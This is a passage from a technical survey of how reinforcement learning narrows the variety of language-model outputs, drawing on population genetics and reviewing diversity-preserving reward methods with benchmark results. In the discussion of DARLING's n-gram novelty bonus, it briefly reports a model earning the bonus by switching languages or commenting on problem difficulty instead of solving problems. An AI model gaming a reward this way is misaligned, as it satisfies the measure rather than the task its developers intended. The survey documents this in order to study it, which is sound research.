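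ModeBench provides a measure of disagreement between models. Across 21 pairs of frontier models, d'Aliberti and colleagues found that four answers from each model in a pair together contained between 0.115 and 0.266 more distinct correct solutions per problem than eight answers from one of them did on average.

Every pair gained, but arithmetic nearly guarantees this. Suppose one model gives a certain solution with probability a and the other gives it with probability b. The mixture takes four attempts from each model, so it misses that solution with probability (1 − a)⁴(1 − b)⁴. This is the geometric mean of (1 − a)⁸ and (1 − b)⁸, the chances that each model alone misses it in eight attempts, and a geometric mean never exceeds the ordinary average. If two models differ, their mixture is therefore expected to cover more solutions than the two models do on average. Only ten of the 21 pairs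 met the harder standard of beating the more varied of the two models. d'Aliberti and colleagues nevertheless write in their main text that mixing two models covers more solutions than either does alone.

The size of the gain is more informative. If each model always repeated one correct solution per problem, the gain would equal the proportion of problems on which the two models had settled on different solutions, roughly 12% to 27%. If chance had picked those solutions from an even start, the models would disagree far more often, for example about 81% of the time on the graph-colouring problems at the third level of difficulty. The models therefore seem to share many preferences, as they would if they had similar head starts. This estimate is rough because the models vary their answers somewhat and sometimes fail, and both can make the gain smaller than the real disagreement. The remaining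 disagreement could come from drift or from differences in data and training methods.

### Training on a random reward

Researchers can isolate drift by training a model on a reward that carries no information. Rad and colleagues did this in their run with J = 0, where the verifier accepted half of all programs, correct or not. No answer then has an advantage on average, whether it is good or bad, common or rare. Sampling noise still changes the model, because about 99% of groups of eight contain both verdicts and so cause an update.

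Average accuracy rose by only 0.6 percentage points, which Rad and colleagues interpret as neutral drift. This fits the prediction that average shares stay the same, but accuracy would also have stayed the same if training had barely changed the model. Averaging over 594 test problems and five runs also hides random movements, because gains on some problems cancel losses on others. A more specific prediction of drift is that the pair diversity of modes should fall within each run but stay at its starting value between runs. However, with two passies over the training problems and groups of eight, the toy update at η = 0.1 predicts that each problem would lose only about 0.25% of its pair diversity, probably too little to measure.

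The loss of pair diversity in ModeBench is also hard to explain by drift, because d'Aliberti and colleagues measured it on new problems, for which the models had drawn no samples during training. Chance events on individual training problems could affect the new ones only through shared parameters, where random updates from different problems tend to cancel. Comparing their five runs for each combination of model, task and algorithm could show whether chance still played a part. If the runs settled on different solutions to the same new problem about as often as two answers from the starting model differed, drift would be the likely cause.

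The missing experiment is to repeat preference training many times from the same starting point. Researchers could take one model after SFT, measure the starting shares of its modes on prompts with several good answers, and train ten or more copies on the same reward model with different random seeds. They could then repeat the series with steps a quarter as large and four times as many updates. This should hardly change the effect of selection, which depends on the sum of the step sizes, but it should reduce drift, which depends on the sum of their squares. In the toy update with groups of eight, the loss from drift would fall from 71% after 1,000 updates at η = 0.1 to 27% after 4,000 updates at η = 0.025.

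## What lost variety costs in repeated attempts and further training

A breeder who keeps only the best few animals in each generation improves a herd quickly but uses up the variation that later improvement depends on. In 1960 the geneticist Alan Robertson calculated the limit to how much improvement a breeding scheme can achieve. Reward training may involve a similar tradeoff. A policy that narrows quickly might gain less from further training, or solve fewer problems when it has many attempts at each.

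### Robertson's limit

As in Fisher's theorem, each generation's gain is proportional to the genetic variance that remains. In animals that carry two copies of every gene, drift removes a fraction 1/(2Ne) of this variance per generation, where Ne is the effective population size. If the first generation gains R₁, the gains add up to

R₁ × [1 + (1 − 1/(2Ne)) + (1 − 1/(2Ne))² + ...] = 2Ne × R₁.

The textbook chapter *Long-term Response* gives this as an upper bound on what selection can gain from a population's initial variation. Barton and Sachdeva (2024), in *Limits to selection on standing variation in an asexual population*, note that Robertson's result assumes gene frequencies change almost as they would by drift alone. This assumption is plausible when a trait depends on very many genes of small effect and sexual reproduction reshuffles them. If selection itself removes much of the variance,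 the total gain is smaller. The calculation also leaves out new mutations.

Stricter selection raises R₁ but leaves fewer parents, and the limit is highest when a breeder keeps half the animals. If the breeder measures 100 animals per generation, keeping the best 10 instead of the best 50 makes the first gain 2.2 times as large, but it cuts the number of parents to a fifth, so the limit is only 44% as high.

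Experiments partly support the theory. *Can quantitative and population genetics help us understand evolutionary computation?* compares its predictions with 50-generation selection experiments on maize, mice and fruit flies, in which the gains were about 10% to 20% lower than predicted. *Optimum selection intensities in artificial selection programmes* (Frankham, 1977) examined fruit flies bred for more bristles. With 100 flies measured per generation, keeping 20% of them gave the larger gain at generation 12, but keeping 40% was ahead by generation 25 and stayed ahead. But with 200 flies, keeping only 10% was still best at generation 50.

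The toy update used earlier to calculate drift has a similar limit. It has an effective population size of G/η², where G is the group size and η the step size, and its first gain is η times the variance of the rewards. Outputs carry only one "copy" of themselves, so the factor of 2 disappears and the limit is

(G/η) × Var(r).

Doubling the step size would double the early gain and halve the limit.

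But selection on a single prompt is usually too strong for this formula to hold. Barton and Sachdeva show that under strong selection an asexual population with normally distributed log fitness gains only about

√(2 log(1.15 × N × s))

standard deviations in total, where N is the population size and s the standard deviation of log fitness. If rewards have a standard deviation of 1 and groups contain eight answers, doubling η from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers this total only from 3.0 to 2.8 standard deviations. Without recombination, the eventual winner must be one of the answers present at the start, and even a very good one is only a few standard deviations above average. On any one prompt, then, fast selection should cost little in final reward.

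### Entropy and reward during training

Cui and colleagues found a regular relation between variety and accuracy. They trained eleven open models from four families with three algorithms and no KL penalty. In the first 200 updates, about a twelfth of the training, token entropy fell by 73% and the models made 76% of their eventual gain in accuracy. The curve that fitted these runs was

R = −a × exp(H) + b,

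where R is accuracy on test problems, H is token entropy, and a and b are fitted constants. Since exp(H) is the effective number of next tokens, each equal reduction in that number brings the same gain in accuracy. Once entropy reaches zero, accuracy has reached its ceiling of b − a. The two percentages fit the formula well. If entropy starts at 0.4 and ends near zero, a 73% fall should bring 77% of the gain.

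This looks like a population using up a fixed stock of variation, but the fit does not show that lower entropy causes higher accuracy. Two quantities that both change quickly and then level off can fit such a curve even if neither affects the other.

*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an entropy bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below its starting value. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition kept rising, although the formula implies that it should hardly change if entropy stays level. Without the bonus, accuracy rose sharply at first but soon levelled off below the other run. Robertson's theory predicts this fast start and lower finish, although an entropy bonus acts more like mutation than like gentler selection.

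A plateau alone is weak evidence that variety has run out. *An integrative genomic analysis of the Longshanks selection experiment* notes that mice bred for nest-building or wheel-running stopped responding to selection after 20 to 25 generations, possibly because other selection opposed the change rather than because variation was gone.

The same researchers also varied how many updates they made from each batch of samples, from one to four. More updates raised the reward on training problems, but average accuracy on other mathematics problems improved by less than 1%, and pass@64 fell. This again resembles the breeder's trade, though they suggest overfitting as the reason.

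Across their runs, entropy correlated only weakly with average accuracy on most benchmarks. The exception was LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, where the correlation was −0.89. Entropy correlated positively with pass@64 on all five mathematics benchmarks, with correlations from 0.13 to 0.59.

Training can improve accuracy without lowering entropy, because rewarding rare outputs raises entropy while rewarding common ones lowers it. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) finds the same for single tokens, and finds that penalties have the opposite effects. Entropy collapsed quickly when they trained only on correct answers but stayed high when they trained only on wrong ones.

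Lower entropy can sometimes help. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) rewards a model only for low token entropy, without checking its answers. But Cui and colleagues' methods for slowing the fall in entropy beat plain GRPO by an average of 2.0% for a seven-billion-parameter model and 6.4% for a larger one, according to the *Recipe* page in the documentation for verl, a training library. The formula therefore describes a common course of training that developers can change.

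Liu derives a more general version from the exponential tilt. Suppose many strategies start out equally common, and the number whose average reward is within a small gap g of the best grows as g^κ. For part of training, the remaining shortfall in reward is then proportional to exp(H/κ), where H is the entropy over strategies. With κ = 1, this is Cui and colleagues' formula. With κ = 2, halving the shortfall requires cutting the effective number of strategies, exp(H), to a quarter. Entropy over strategies can fall while token entropy rises, so token measurements may not test the law.

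### Base models overtake trained ones

Average accuracy measures how well a model does on one attempt. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares how models do over many attempts, before and after verifier training, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The mathematics models came from the Qwen and Llama families and had 7 to 32 billion parameters.

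The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark as attempts increased into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9% ahead at 128 attempts. DAPO-32B and another model trained for harder problems were nearly 30% ahead of their base models on AIME 2024 with one attempt, but lost that lead as attempts increased.

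With so many attempts, a model may reach the right number by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model could solve. The base model had at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Lucky guesses are unlikely in programming, where an answer must pass tests. Yue and colleagues conclude that verifier training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, and does not add new ones.

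For a single prompt, pass@k depends only on the total probability P of a correct answer, so losing variety among the correct answers cannot by itself cause this reversal. If P rose on every prompt, the trained model would stay ahead at every k. If the base model overtakes it, training must have lowered P on some prompts.

### Why a gain can require a loss

Liu's paper of October 2026 offers an explanation. It treats a policy as a mixture of strategies that apply to many prompts. The policy uses strategy j with probability w_j, and that strategy solves prompt x with probability q_xj. The chance of solving the prompt is then

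p_x = Σ w_j q_xj.

Suppose each strategy is the only one that solves some prompts. The probabilities w_j must add up to 1, so training can make one strategy more common only by making another rarer. Any change in the mixture that raises pass@1 therefore lowers the success rate on the prompts that depend on the rarer strategies.

For example, suppose a policy chooses between two strategies on ten prompts. Strategy A can solve seven of the prompts and strategy B the other three, and each succeeds 20% of the time on the prompts it can solve. Training raises the policy's use of A from 60% of attempts to 95%. Its success rate on each of A's prompts rises from 12% to 19%, and on each of B's it falls from 8% to 1%.

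| Attempts per prompt | Solved before training | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.8% | 13.6% |
| 8 | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| 64 | 99.8% | 84.2% |
| 256 | almost 100% | 97.7% |

Liu also states that such a trade exists exactly when every prompt can be given a positive weight so that all strategies have the same weighted total of successes. In the example, a weight of 3 for each of A's prompts and 7 for each of B's gives both strategies a total of 4.2. Any mixture of the two also totals 4.2, so a gain on one prompt always means a loss on another.

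A developer can limit the loss by accepting a smaller gain. If every prompt had to keep at least half its original success rate, the policy would have to use B at least 20% of the time, and pass@1 could not exceed 12.4%. If no prompt's success rate were allowed to fall, pass@1 could not rise.

The strategies need not be perfectly exclusive. Liu shows that it is enough for each strategy to work well on some prompts where all the others rarely succeed. The paper's appendix assumes that every strategy has some chance of succeeding on every prompt, which contradicts strict exclusivity, but the argument above does not need that assumption.

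The result does not hold if one strategy does at least as well as the others on every prompt. If A also solved B's three prompts 20% of the time, moving all the probability to A would raise success on A's prompts and leave success on B's unchanged.

A generalist can also remove the trade, even when each strategy is the best at something. Liu gives an example with three strategies and three prompts:

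| Prompt | Specialist 1 | Specialist 2 | Generalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100% | 90% | 96% |
| Second | 90% | 100% | 96% |
| Third | 50% | 50% | 100% |

A policy that uses the two specialists 60% and 40% of the time solves the three prompts with probabilities of 96%, 94% and 50%. If it switches entirely to the generalist, these become 96%, 96% and 100%, so none of the three probabilities falls.

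Even when training must lower success on some prompt, the base model need not overtake the trained one as attempts increase. Liu proves that it will if only strategies with below-average success can solve the prompts that were hardest at the start. B meets this condition in the two-strategy example. It would not if A solved nine of the ten prompts 20% of the time and B solved the last one 90% of the time. Moving from a 60/40 mixture to 80/20 would then halve success on B's prompt, from 36% to 18%, but raise success on the nine harder prompts from 12% to 16%, and the trained model would stay ahead at every number of attempts.

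The theorem holds under its assumptions, but it is unclear whether it describes real models, because Liu did not identify any model's strategies or measure which problems each strategy solves. Liu applied the theory to published figures for Qwen2.5-7B on Omni-MATH, where GRPO's lead over the base model shrank from 14.9 points with one attempt to 3.0 with 64, and the base model led by 0.8 with 256. On the easier MATH500, the base model did not overtake GRPO within 256 attempts. Both results are compatible with the theorem, but a 0.8-point difference is small, and other explanations would also fit.

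The best demonstration of the mechanism is still the artificial experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues, in which rewarding one of two characters destroyed the model's accuracy on questions that only the other character would answer.

### Evidence that training can add solutions

Chen and colleagues argue that falling pass@k can hide real gains. They followed the problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had failed in all 256 attempts before training. During ordinary verifier training, the model began to solve some of them, mostly early on, but it stopped solving a larger number that it had solved before. Some of these changes would happen by chance. If a model solves a problem in 1 of 500 attempts on average, it has a 60% chance of failing all 256 attempts, and without any further training it would have a 40% chance of solving the problem in another 256.

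A second experiment is more convincing because it compares success over whole benchmarks. When the researchers updated the model only on problems for which all eight sampled answers were wrong, its pass@256 rose above the base model's on two difficult benchmarks. Pass@256 tended to fall when they used only problems that the model already solved more often. The failed problems provided no correct answers to reward, so the model could learn from them only by making the sampled wrong answers less likely. This left more probability for everything else it might write, including correct solutions too rare to have appeared in the samples.

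Chen and colleagues then built Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), a method that gives the most weight to problems the model failed in all eight attempts and ignores those it solved in at least half of them. It also reduces the weight of rewards for correct answers. The table shows pass@256 for BBG and REINFORCE.

| Benchmark | Before training | REINFORCE | BBG |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 96.2% | 92.0% | 96.6% |
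| OlympiadBench | 78.5% | 68.7% | 78.5% |
| MinervaMath | 80.9% | 72.4% | 81.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 53.3% | 50.0% | 63.3% |

BBG also raised single-attempt accuracy on all four benchmarks, by 2.5 to 12.7 points. Much of the usual loss is therefore avoidable, at least up to 256 attempts. These results are weaker evidence that training extended what the model could solve, because pass@256 hardly changed on the first three benchmarks and the ten-point gain on AIME 2025 amounts to three problems out of 30. The model may also have become worse at individual problems even where the average did not fall, so these results do not contradict Liu's theorem.

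Other researchers make stronger claims for longer or better-ordered training. According to Liu, ProRL's developers argue that prolonged reinforcement learning expands the range of problems a model can solve and keeps it ahead of its base model at large k. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that curriculum training can also enable a model to solve problems its base model can't. Wu and colleagues, whose comparison included ProRL, found such gains only on selected tasks.

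### Fixed and changing strategies

The two sides differ over whether training can do more than change how often a policy uses each strategy. In Liu's model it cannot, because the set of strategies and each strategy's success rate on every prompt are fixed. Robertson's limit depends on a similar assumption, because it counts only the variation present at the start.

In breeding, that assumption fails over long periods. *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era* describes maize that breeders in Illinois have selected for oil content for over 100 generations. The lines bred for high oil have kept responding to selection, probably because many genes affect the trait and perhaps because new mutations have arisen. *Limits to the Rate of Adaptive Substitution in Sexual Populations* adds that even populations that start with no variation respond to selection after a delay, once mutation has produced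 some variation.

Reward training can also change the strategies themselves, since it adjusts the parameters that carry them out. A model may learn to make fewer slips in algebra, or to apply a method to problems on which it used to fail. In the two-strategy example, suppose training also raises A's success rate on B's prompts from zero to 10%. With A used 95% of the time, the policy then solves each of those prompts with probability 10.5%, compared with 8% before training, so the loss disappears. Imitating another model can bring in strategies from outside, much as migration brings new variants into a population. Yue and colleagues found that models trained on a stronger model's answers, unlike those trained with a verifier, could solve problems that their base model could not.

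Training can produce large practical gains even when the set of strategies is fixed. If a correct solution has a probability of one in a million, 256 attempts will find it about 0.03% of the time. If training raises that probability to one in a hundred, they will find it 92% of the time. In Liu's model this is only a shift towards an existing strategy, but in a pass@256 test it would count as a new ability. Yue and colleagues saw few such gains in models of up to 32 billion parameters that had mostly trained on narrow sets of mathematics or programming problems.

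## Rewards that favour rare outputs

A policy keeps several good answers only if something limits the most common one. In many flowering plants, pollen cannot fertilise a plant that carries the same variant of a certain gene. Pollen with a rare variant can fertilise almost every plant it reaches, so rare variants spread until they lose their advantage, and one population can keep dozens of variants. Biologists call this negative frequency dependence, meaning that a type does better the rarer it is. Developers can create the same effect in training by giving larger rewards to answers that few other samples resemble.

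### Fitness sharing

Evolutionary computation is a family of search methods in which a program copies and alters its best solutions over many generations. To stop one kind of solution from taking over, some of these programs use fitness sharing. It splits a type's payoff among all its members, much as animals at a feeding site split the food there. If type i has reward r_i and share p_i, its fitness is

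r_i / p_i.

The average fitness is Σ p_i × (r_i / p_i), which equals R, the sum of all the rewards. The replicator equation then becomes

dp_i/dt = r_i − R × p_i.

A share stops changing when p_i = r_i / R. Every type therefore ends up with a share proportional to its reward, whatever the starting shares were.

A milder rule multiplies the reward by 1 − p_i, the chance that another random sample belongs to a different type. The table compares the final shares under both rules with those under a KL penalty, for three types that are equally common in the reference model.

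| Fitness of type i | Rewards 1.0, 0.9, 0.5 | Rewards 11.0, 10.9, 10.5 |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 73%, 27%, 0.5% | 73%, 27%, 0.5% |
| Fitness sharing, r_i / p_i | 42%, 38%, 21% | 34%, 34%, 32% |
| Milder rule, r_i × (1 − p_i) | 51%, 46%, 3% | 35%, 34%, 31% |

Fitness sharing keeps all three types common. Under the milder rule, the third type barely survives, and it would disappear if its reward were below 0.47.

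In the last column, adding ten points to every reward changes nothing under a KL penalty but makes both sharing rules almost insensitive to quality. This is a problem for learned rewards because Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero, so the result of sharing depends on an arbitrary constant. One solution is to share e^r instead of r. The final shares are then proportional to e^r, and a 60/40 preference produces a 60/40 split.

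A second difficulty is that there are so many kinds of poor answers. Suppose ten good types each earn a reward of 1 and a thousand poor types each earn 0.1. Under fitness sharing, the poor types together end up with 91% of the population. A verifier avoids both problems by giving wrong answers a reward of exactly zero, which stays zero however rare those answers are.

### Counting copies in a group

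*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* brings fitness sharing to GRPO under the name inverse probability scaling. It replaces the reward of answer i with

r_i / max(f_i, ε),

where f_i is the answer's frequency in the sampled group and ε limits the bonus for very rare answers. If eight correct answers consist of six copies of A and two of B, each A earns 1.33 and each B earns 4. The group's mean is 2, so training makes A less likely and B more likely. Plain GRPO would learn nothing from this group.

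The division also cancels the factor p_i in softmax policy gradient, which otherwise favours the more common of two answers with equal reward. The log of their probability ratio now changes at the rate −R(p_i − p_j), so the more common answer's lead shrinks.

The paper tested the method on HypoSpace, a benchmark whose problems have many valid answers that a program can list in full. The model, Gemma-3 4B, had to propose causal graphs that fit the results of interventions, block structures that fit a view from above, and Boolean expressions that fit a set of observations. After GRPO, its samples covered 16%, 32% and 10% of the valid answers on the three tasks. With inverse probability scaling, they covered 44%, 90% and 61%. These figures are direct evidence of greater variety, but they don't show how often a sampled answer was valid.

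The result depends on the settings. The 44% for causal graphs came from groups of 16 with ε = 0.2, the best of 15 combinations. At that ε, every answer that makes up less than a fifth of the group gets the same fivefold bonus, so the method mainly holds back dominant answers. Groups of 32 with the same ε covered only 26%, and groups of four covered 18%. A small group gives a crude estimate of frequency, and an answer missing from it gets no bonus unless training also reuses stored answers.

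The method protects only the differences that the program checks. In the paper's grid experiment, the agent still settled on a few routes to each end point.

Counting copies also fails when every sample is unique. In a group of eight, each answer then has a frequency of 1/8, so every reward grows by the same factor and GRPO's standardisation cancels that factor. This would happen with essays, and perhaps with many of the molecules in the paper's drug-design test. When the researchers replaced the training algorithm of REINVENT, a program that designs molecules, the number of high-scoring molecules rose from 418 to 1,580 on one task, but some of the gain may come from the change of algorithm. The baseline is also uncertain, because *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* reports 1,614 for unmodified REINVENT on its version of the task.

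### Probability as a measure of rarity

Several methods measure rarity by a text's probability instead of a count, which works poorly for long texts. If two 500-token solutions differ by 0.02 in average log-probability per token, one is about 22,000 times less likely than the other, even though both may solve the problem the same way in slightly different words.

Lochab and colleagues want a policy to give every correct answer the same probability, partly because such a policy is robust. If three of ten equally likely solutions stop working, the policy still succeeds 70% of the time, whereas a policy that relies on one solution may lose everything. Their method, Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization (UCPO), maximises

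log P − τ × KL(u, q).

Here P is the chance of a correct answer, q is the policy's distribution over correct answers, and u is the uniform distribution over them. In practice, UCPO takes GRPO's total score for the n correct answers in a group and divides it among them with the weights

w_i = (1 − τ)/n + τ × (1/q_i) / Σ(1/q_j).

When texts are long, nearly all of the second term goes to the least likely answer. With four correct answers and τ = 0.2, a value used in the experiments, that answer gets a weight of 0.4 and the others get 0.2 each. UCPO then acts as a moderate bonus for the most unusual text and does little to equalise the different methods.

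The objective also allows some concentration early in training. Under softmax policy gradient, the log ratio of two correct answers changes at the rate

(q_i − q_j) × (1 − τ − P).

At τ = 0.2, the gap between the more common answer and the less common one keeps growing until accuracy passes 80%. The correction should be strongest when every answer is correct, but GRPO's scores are then zero, so UCPO has nothing to redistribute.

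Even so, UCPO made solutions somewhat more varied. For each correct solution, Lochab and colleagues measured the share of its mathematical expressions that appeared in no other correct solution to the same problem. This share averaged 0.215 after UCPO and 0.182 after GRPO. A general entropy bonus lowered it to 0.154.

Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), the method that *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* proposes, measures rarity under the fixed reference model. Developers set a quality threshold, and answers below it keep their rewards. Among the answers above it, MARA picks as its anchor, z, the one that the reference model finds most likely. It then gives every answer i above the threshold the reward

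r_z + β × log(ref_z / ref_i).

In the formula for the KL-penalised optimum, the two ref_i terms cancel, so all the good answers end up equally likely. The bonus never changes during training, so the frequency dependence comes from the KL penalty. The fitness of a good answer is now a constant minus β log p_i. When β is small, the pull towards equal probabilities is weak. With β = 0.001, an answer ten times as common as another has a fitness only 0.002 lower.

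In one test, Qwen2.5-3B had to produce either 1 or 2 and received the same reward for either. With an ordinary KL penalty, all but one of the runs settled on a single number, usually 1, which was more likely under the starting model. Many of the MARA runs ended close to an even split and were about as accurate. Probability works well as a measure of frequency here because each answer is short and has essentially one wording.

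Gai and colleagues treat correct and wrong answers differently in a method they call differential smoothing. It adds −γ log p_i to the score of a correct answer and +γ′ log p_i to the score of a wrong one. Since log-probabilities are negative, unlikely correct answers gain most and unlikely wrong answers lose most. In the theoretical version, which uses the reference model's probabilities, the optimum for correct answers is proportional to

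ref_i^(1 − γ/β).

When γ = β, all correct answers become equally likely, as with MARA. When γ is greater than β, the texts that were rarest become the most common. The exponent has the same form as the one for raters' preference for typical text, 1 + α/β, but its second term has the opposite sign, so a bonus with γ = α would exactly cancel that bias.

In training, Gai and colleagues calculate the bonus from the current policy's probabilities, and it can be large. On Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, they set γ to 0.03, so a correct answer with a log-probability of −50 would gain 1.5 points. That is more than the 1.29 points GRPO gives each correct answer when three of eight answers are correct.

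They also show why wrong answers should not receive the bonus. An entropy bonus for all answers lowered pass@8 by 9% on a task with an average of 1.5 solutions per problem, and raised it by 3.4% on one with an average of 15.7. When a problem has few solutions, most of the extra variety consists of errors.

Differential smoothing also avoided the usual loss relative to the base model when many attempts are allowed. In one comparison, GRPO was 9.5 points ahead of the base model with one attempt but 3.8 points behind with 8,192. Differential smoothing was 12.7 points ahead with one attempt and 1.6 points ahead with 8,192.

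### Judging which answers differ

For stories and advice, neither exact copies nor probabilities identify modes well. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead trained a classifier to decide whether two answers are equivalent. They used human judgements to train it for general requests and labels from Llama-3.3-70B to train it for mathematics. Their method, DARLING, multiplies each answer's reward by the fraction of the other answers in its group that the classifier labels as different from it.

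For a mode with share p_i, that fraction averages 1 − p_i, so DARLING follows the milder sharing rule. The multiplier cannot exceed 1, which limits what a single odd answer can gain. When rewards are negative, however, the multiplier favours common answers. An answer with a reward of −2 keeps that reward if no other answer resembles it, but its reward rises to −0.4 if 80% of the others do.

Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against a reward model on 10,000 user requests. They compared the classifier with a simpler bonus for four-word sequences found in no other answer, and ran each version with and without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. The table gives the win rate on AlpacaEval, where a model judges the answers, and the number of distinct answers per prompt on NoveltyBench.

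| Reward | With division: win rate, distinct answers | Without division: win rate, distinct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 48.7%, 2.08 | 52.6%, 2.28 |
| Quality × new word sequences | 48.5%, 2.79 | 53.8%, 3.59 |
| Quality × classifier (DARLING) | 51.6%, 3.35 | 55.2%, 5.49 |

Much of DARLING's gain in variety depended on leaving out the division of scores. On a single prompt, dividing every score by the same number changes the speed of selection but not the balance between quality and variety. Li and colleagues attribute the improvement to reduced noise, since the division can give the reward model's errors on one prompt as much weight as real differences on another.

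The bonus for new word sequences did worst in mathematics. After training with it, Qwen3-4B-Base solved 22.5% of problems at the first attempt, compared with 23.4% after plain GRPO. The model often earned the bonus by switching to another language or by commenting on how hard the problem was.

A classifier is harder to exploit in this way, but the outcome depends on how it groups answers. Suppose two methods are equally good, and the classifier splits the first into three groups because of differences in wording. Fitness sharing then gives the first method 75% of the probability and the second 25%. NoveltyBench also sorts answers with a classifier, which was trained on the same human judgements as DARLING's. Some of the measured gain may therefore come from the policy learning to satisfy that kind of classifier.

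In one example from the paper, a user wanted one shop for a leather wallet and no explanation. Llama-3.3-70B answered "Amazon" all four times. After training with DARLING, it named three different shops in four answers, but added a long justification each time.

Li and colleagues also tested DivPO, which builds preference pairs for DPO by choosing the most unusual of the good answers as the winner and the least unusual as the loser. DivPO gave 4.34 distinct answers, but its win rate of 43.5% was below that of plain GRPO. If developers collect the pairs only once, training keeps favouring an unusual answer after it has become common.

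Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, limit how much novelty can count. Their method, EVOL-RL, trains on mathematics problems without known solutions and treats the most common final answer in a group as correct. Solutions that reach this answer earn between 0.5 and 1, and the others earn between −1 and −0.5. Within each range, the reward depends on

1 − (s + m)/2,

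where s is a solution's average embedding similarity to others in the same range, and m is its similarity to the closest solution in the whole group.

Because the ranges do not overlap, a minority answer cannot receive a higher reward than a majority one, however novel it is. But EVOL-RL stretches the novelty scores to fill each range, so two solutions that differ only trivially can receive rewards of 0.5 and 1. The novelty reward still helped. After training on 500 problems, Qwen3-4B-Base solved 19.0% of AIME 2024 problems on the first attempt and 43.2% within 16 attempts, compared with 12.1% and 27.0% when trained without the novelty reward.

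Zhou and colleagues also prove that a small enough bonus for dissimilarity preserves every kind of correct solution without adding wrong ones. If two answers count as either the same or different, the objective is accuracy plus λ times pair diversity. Any positive λ below one half works, because a wrong answer then never gains enough from being rare to match a correct one.

### Results with verifiers and learned rewards

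The next table shows each method's change relative to its own baseline, which is GRPO unless noted. The rows cannot be compared directly because they use different models, tasks and measures.

| Method and models | Source of reward | Quality | Variety or coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCPO, three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters | Verifier | Pass@1: −2.0, +0.2, −0.1 points | Pass@64: +3.5, +3.6, +4.8 points |
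| Differential smoothing, several models up to 8 billion parameters | Verifier | Pass@1: +0.2 to +2.9 points | Pass@64: +0.5 to +6.7 points |
| DARLING, Qwen3 4B and 14B | Verifier | Pass@1: +3.5, +1.9 points | Pass@128: +7.6, +10.2 points |
| EVOL-RL, Qwen3 4B and 8B, against majority voting alone | Majority vote | Pass@1: +5.3 points | Pass@16: +11.8 points |
| DARLING, Llama 8B and 70B | Reward model | Win rate: +6.5, +7.1 points | Distinct answers: 2.08 to 5.49, 2.31 to 4.26 |
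| MARA with forward KL, Qwen3-1.7B, against RLOO (a similar algorithm) | Reward model | Score from a second reward model: 1.28 to 1.60 | Distinct answers: 3.88 to 4.62 |

With a verifier, variety seems to increase with little loss of accuracy, and accuracy often improves too. But most of these results use pass@k, which also rises when only accuracy improves. Coverage of valid answers on HypoSpace is better evidence that a policy spreads its probability over more solutions.

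The evidence from learned rewards is more limited and depends more on how the researchers measured variety. MARA with forward KL raised the number of distinct answers, but its average embedding distance was 0.193, almost the same as RLOO's 0.192 and below the original model's 0.220. With the usual reverse KL, MARA produced 4.14 distinct answers, a gain of about one standard error. For DARLING, a language model judged quality and a closely related classifier counted distinct answers, so human ratings would be a useful check.

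Under the theory, the two kinds of reward need different designs. When a verifier can also identify modes, as in graph colouring, developers can divide the reward by each mode's frequency in the group. Every valid mode then tends towards an equal share of outputs, and wrong answers gain nothing from being rare. For longer mathematical solutions, a program can check only the final answer, so a classifier has to group the solutions by method. DARLING's bounded multiplier is then safer than a bonus that grows without limit as a text becomes less probable.

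For a learned reward, a quality threshold like MARA's seems the best starting point, because it gives poor answers no reward for being rare. It also treats all answers above the threshold as equally good, so small errors in the reward model no longer affect which of them are selected. Developers could then use a classifier to sort those answers into modes and divide each answer's reward by the size of its mode, which would avoid using the probabilities of long texts.

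MARA sets its threshold for learned rewards as a percentile of each batch, so if all the answers in a batch are poor, the best still count as good. The threshold also removes real preferences among acceptable answers, so a 60/40 preference becomes an even split. Developers who want answers to reflect how many people prefer each one would do better to share e^r among the modes that pass the threshold.

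## Storing rare answers and training separate models

A bonus for rare answers works only if a rare answer appears among the current samples. If a policy finds a correct solution once in a thousand attempts, a group of 16 samples misses it 98% of the time, leaving nothing to reward. Breeders and conservationists face the same problem with variants that few living animals carry. They limit how unequally animals reproduce, and they preserve some variation in frozen genetic material or separate herds. Developers can similarly store answers, keep old checkpoints and train separate models.

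### How breeders and conservationists keep variation

Wright (1931), in *Evolution in Mendelian Populations*, introduced effective population size and recognised that unequal reproduction lowers it. Mergeay, Gargiulo and colleagues (2026), in *The Importance of Effective Population Size in Conservation and Biodiversity Monitoring*, retell one of his examples, a breed of nearly 700 horses with an effective size of about two dozen, mainly because breeders favoured a few stallions. Waples (2024), in *The Ne/N ratio in applied conservation*, gives a simple approximation for a population of constant size N:

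Ne / N ≈ 2 / (1 + φ).

Here Ne is the effective size and φ is the variance in the number of offspring per parent, divided by the mean. If chance alone decides who reproduces, φ is 1 and Ne equals N. If every parent leaves the same number of offspring, φ is 0 and Ne doubles. Zoos therefore try to equalise family sizes and the contributions of their founding animals, as *Can sexual selection theory inform genetic management of captive populations?* describes.

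Commercial breeders cannot go that far, because they want the best parents to leave more offspring. *Optimal cross selection for long-term genetic gain in two-part programs* simulated 20 years of crop breeding. Programmes that bred rapidly from only the top-ranked plants had effective sizes between 2.6 and 7.2. Programmes that also chose crosses to preserve variation made their largest gains at an effective size of about 11.

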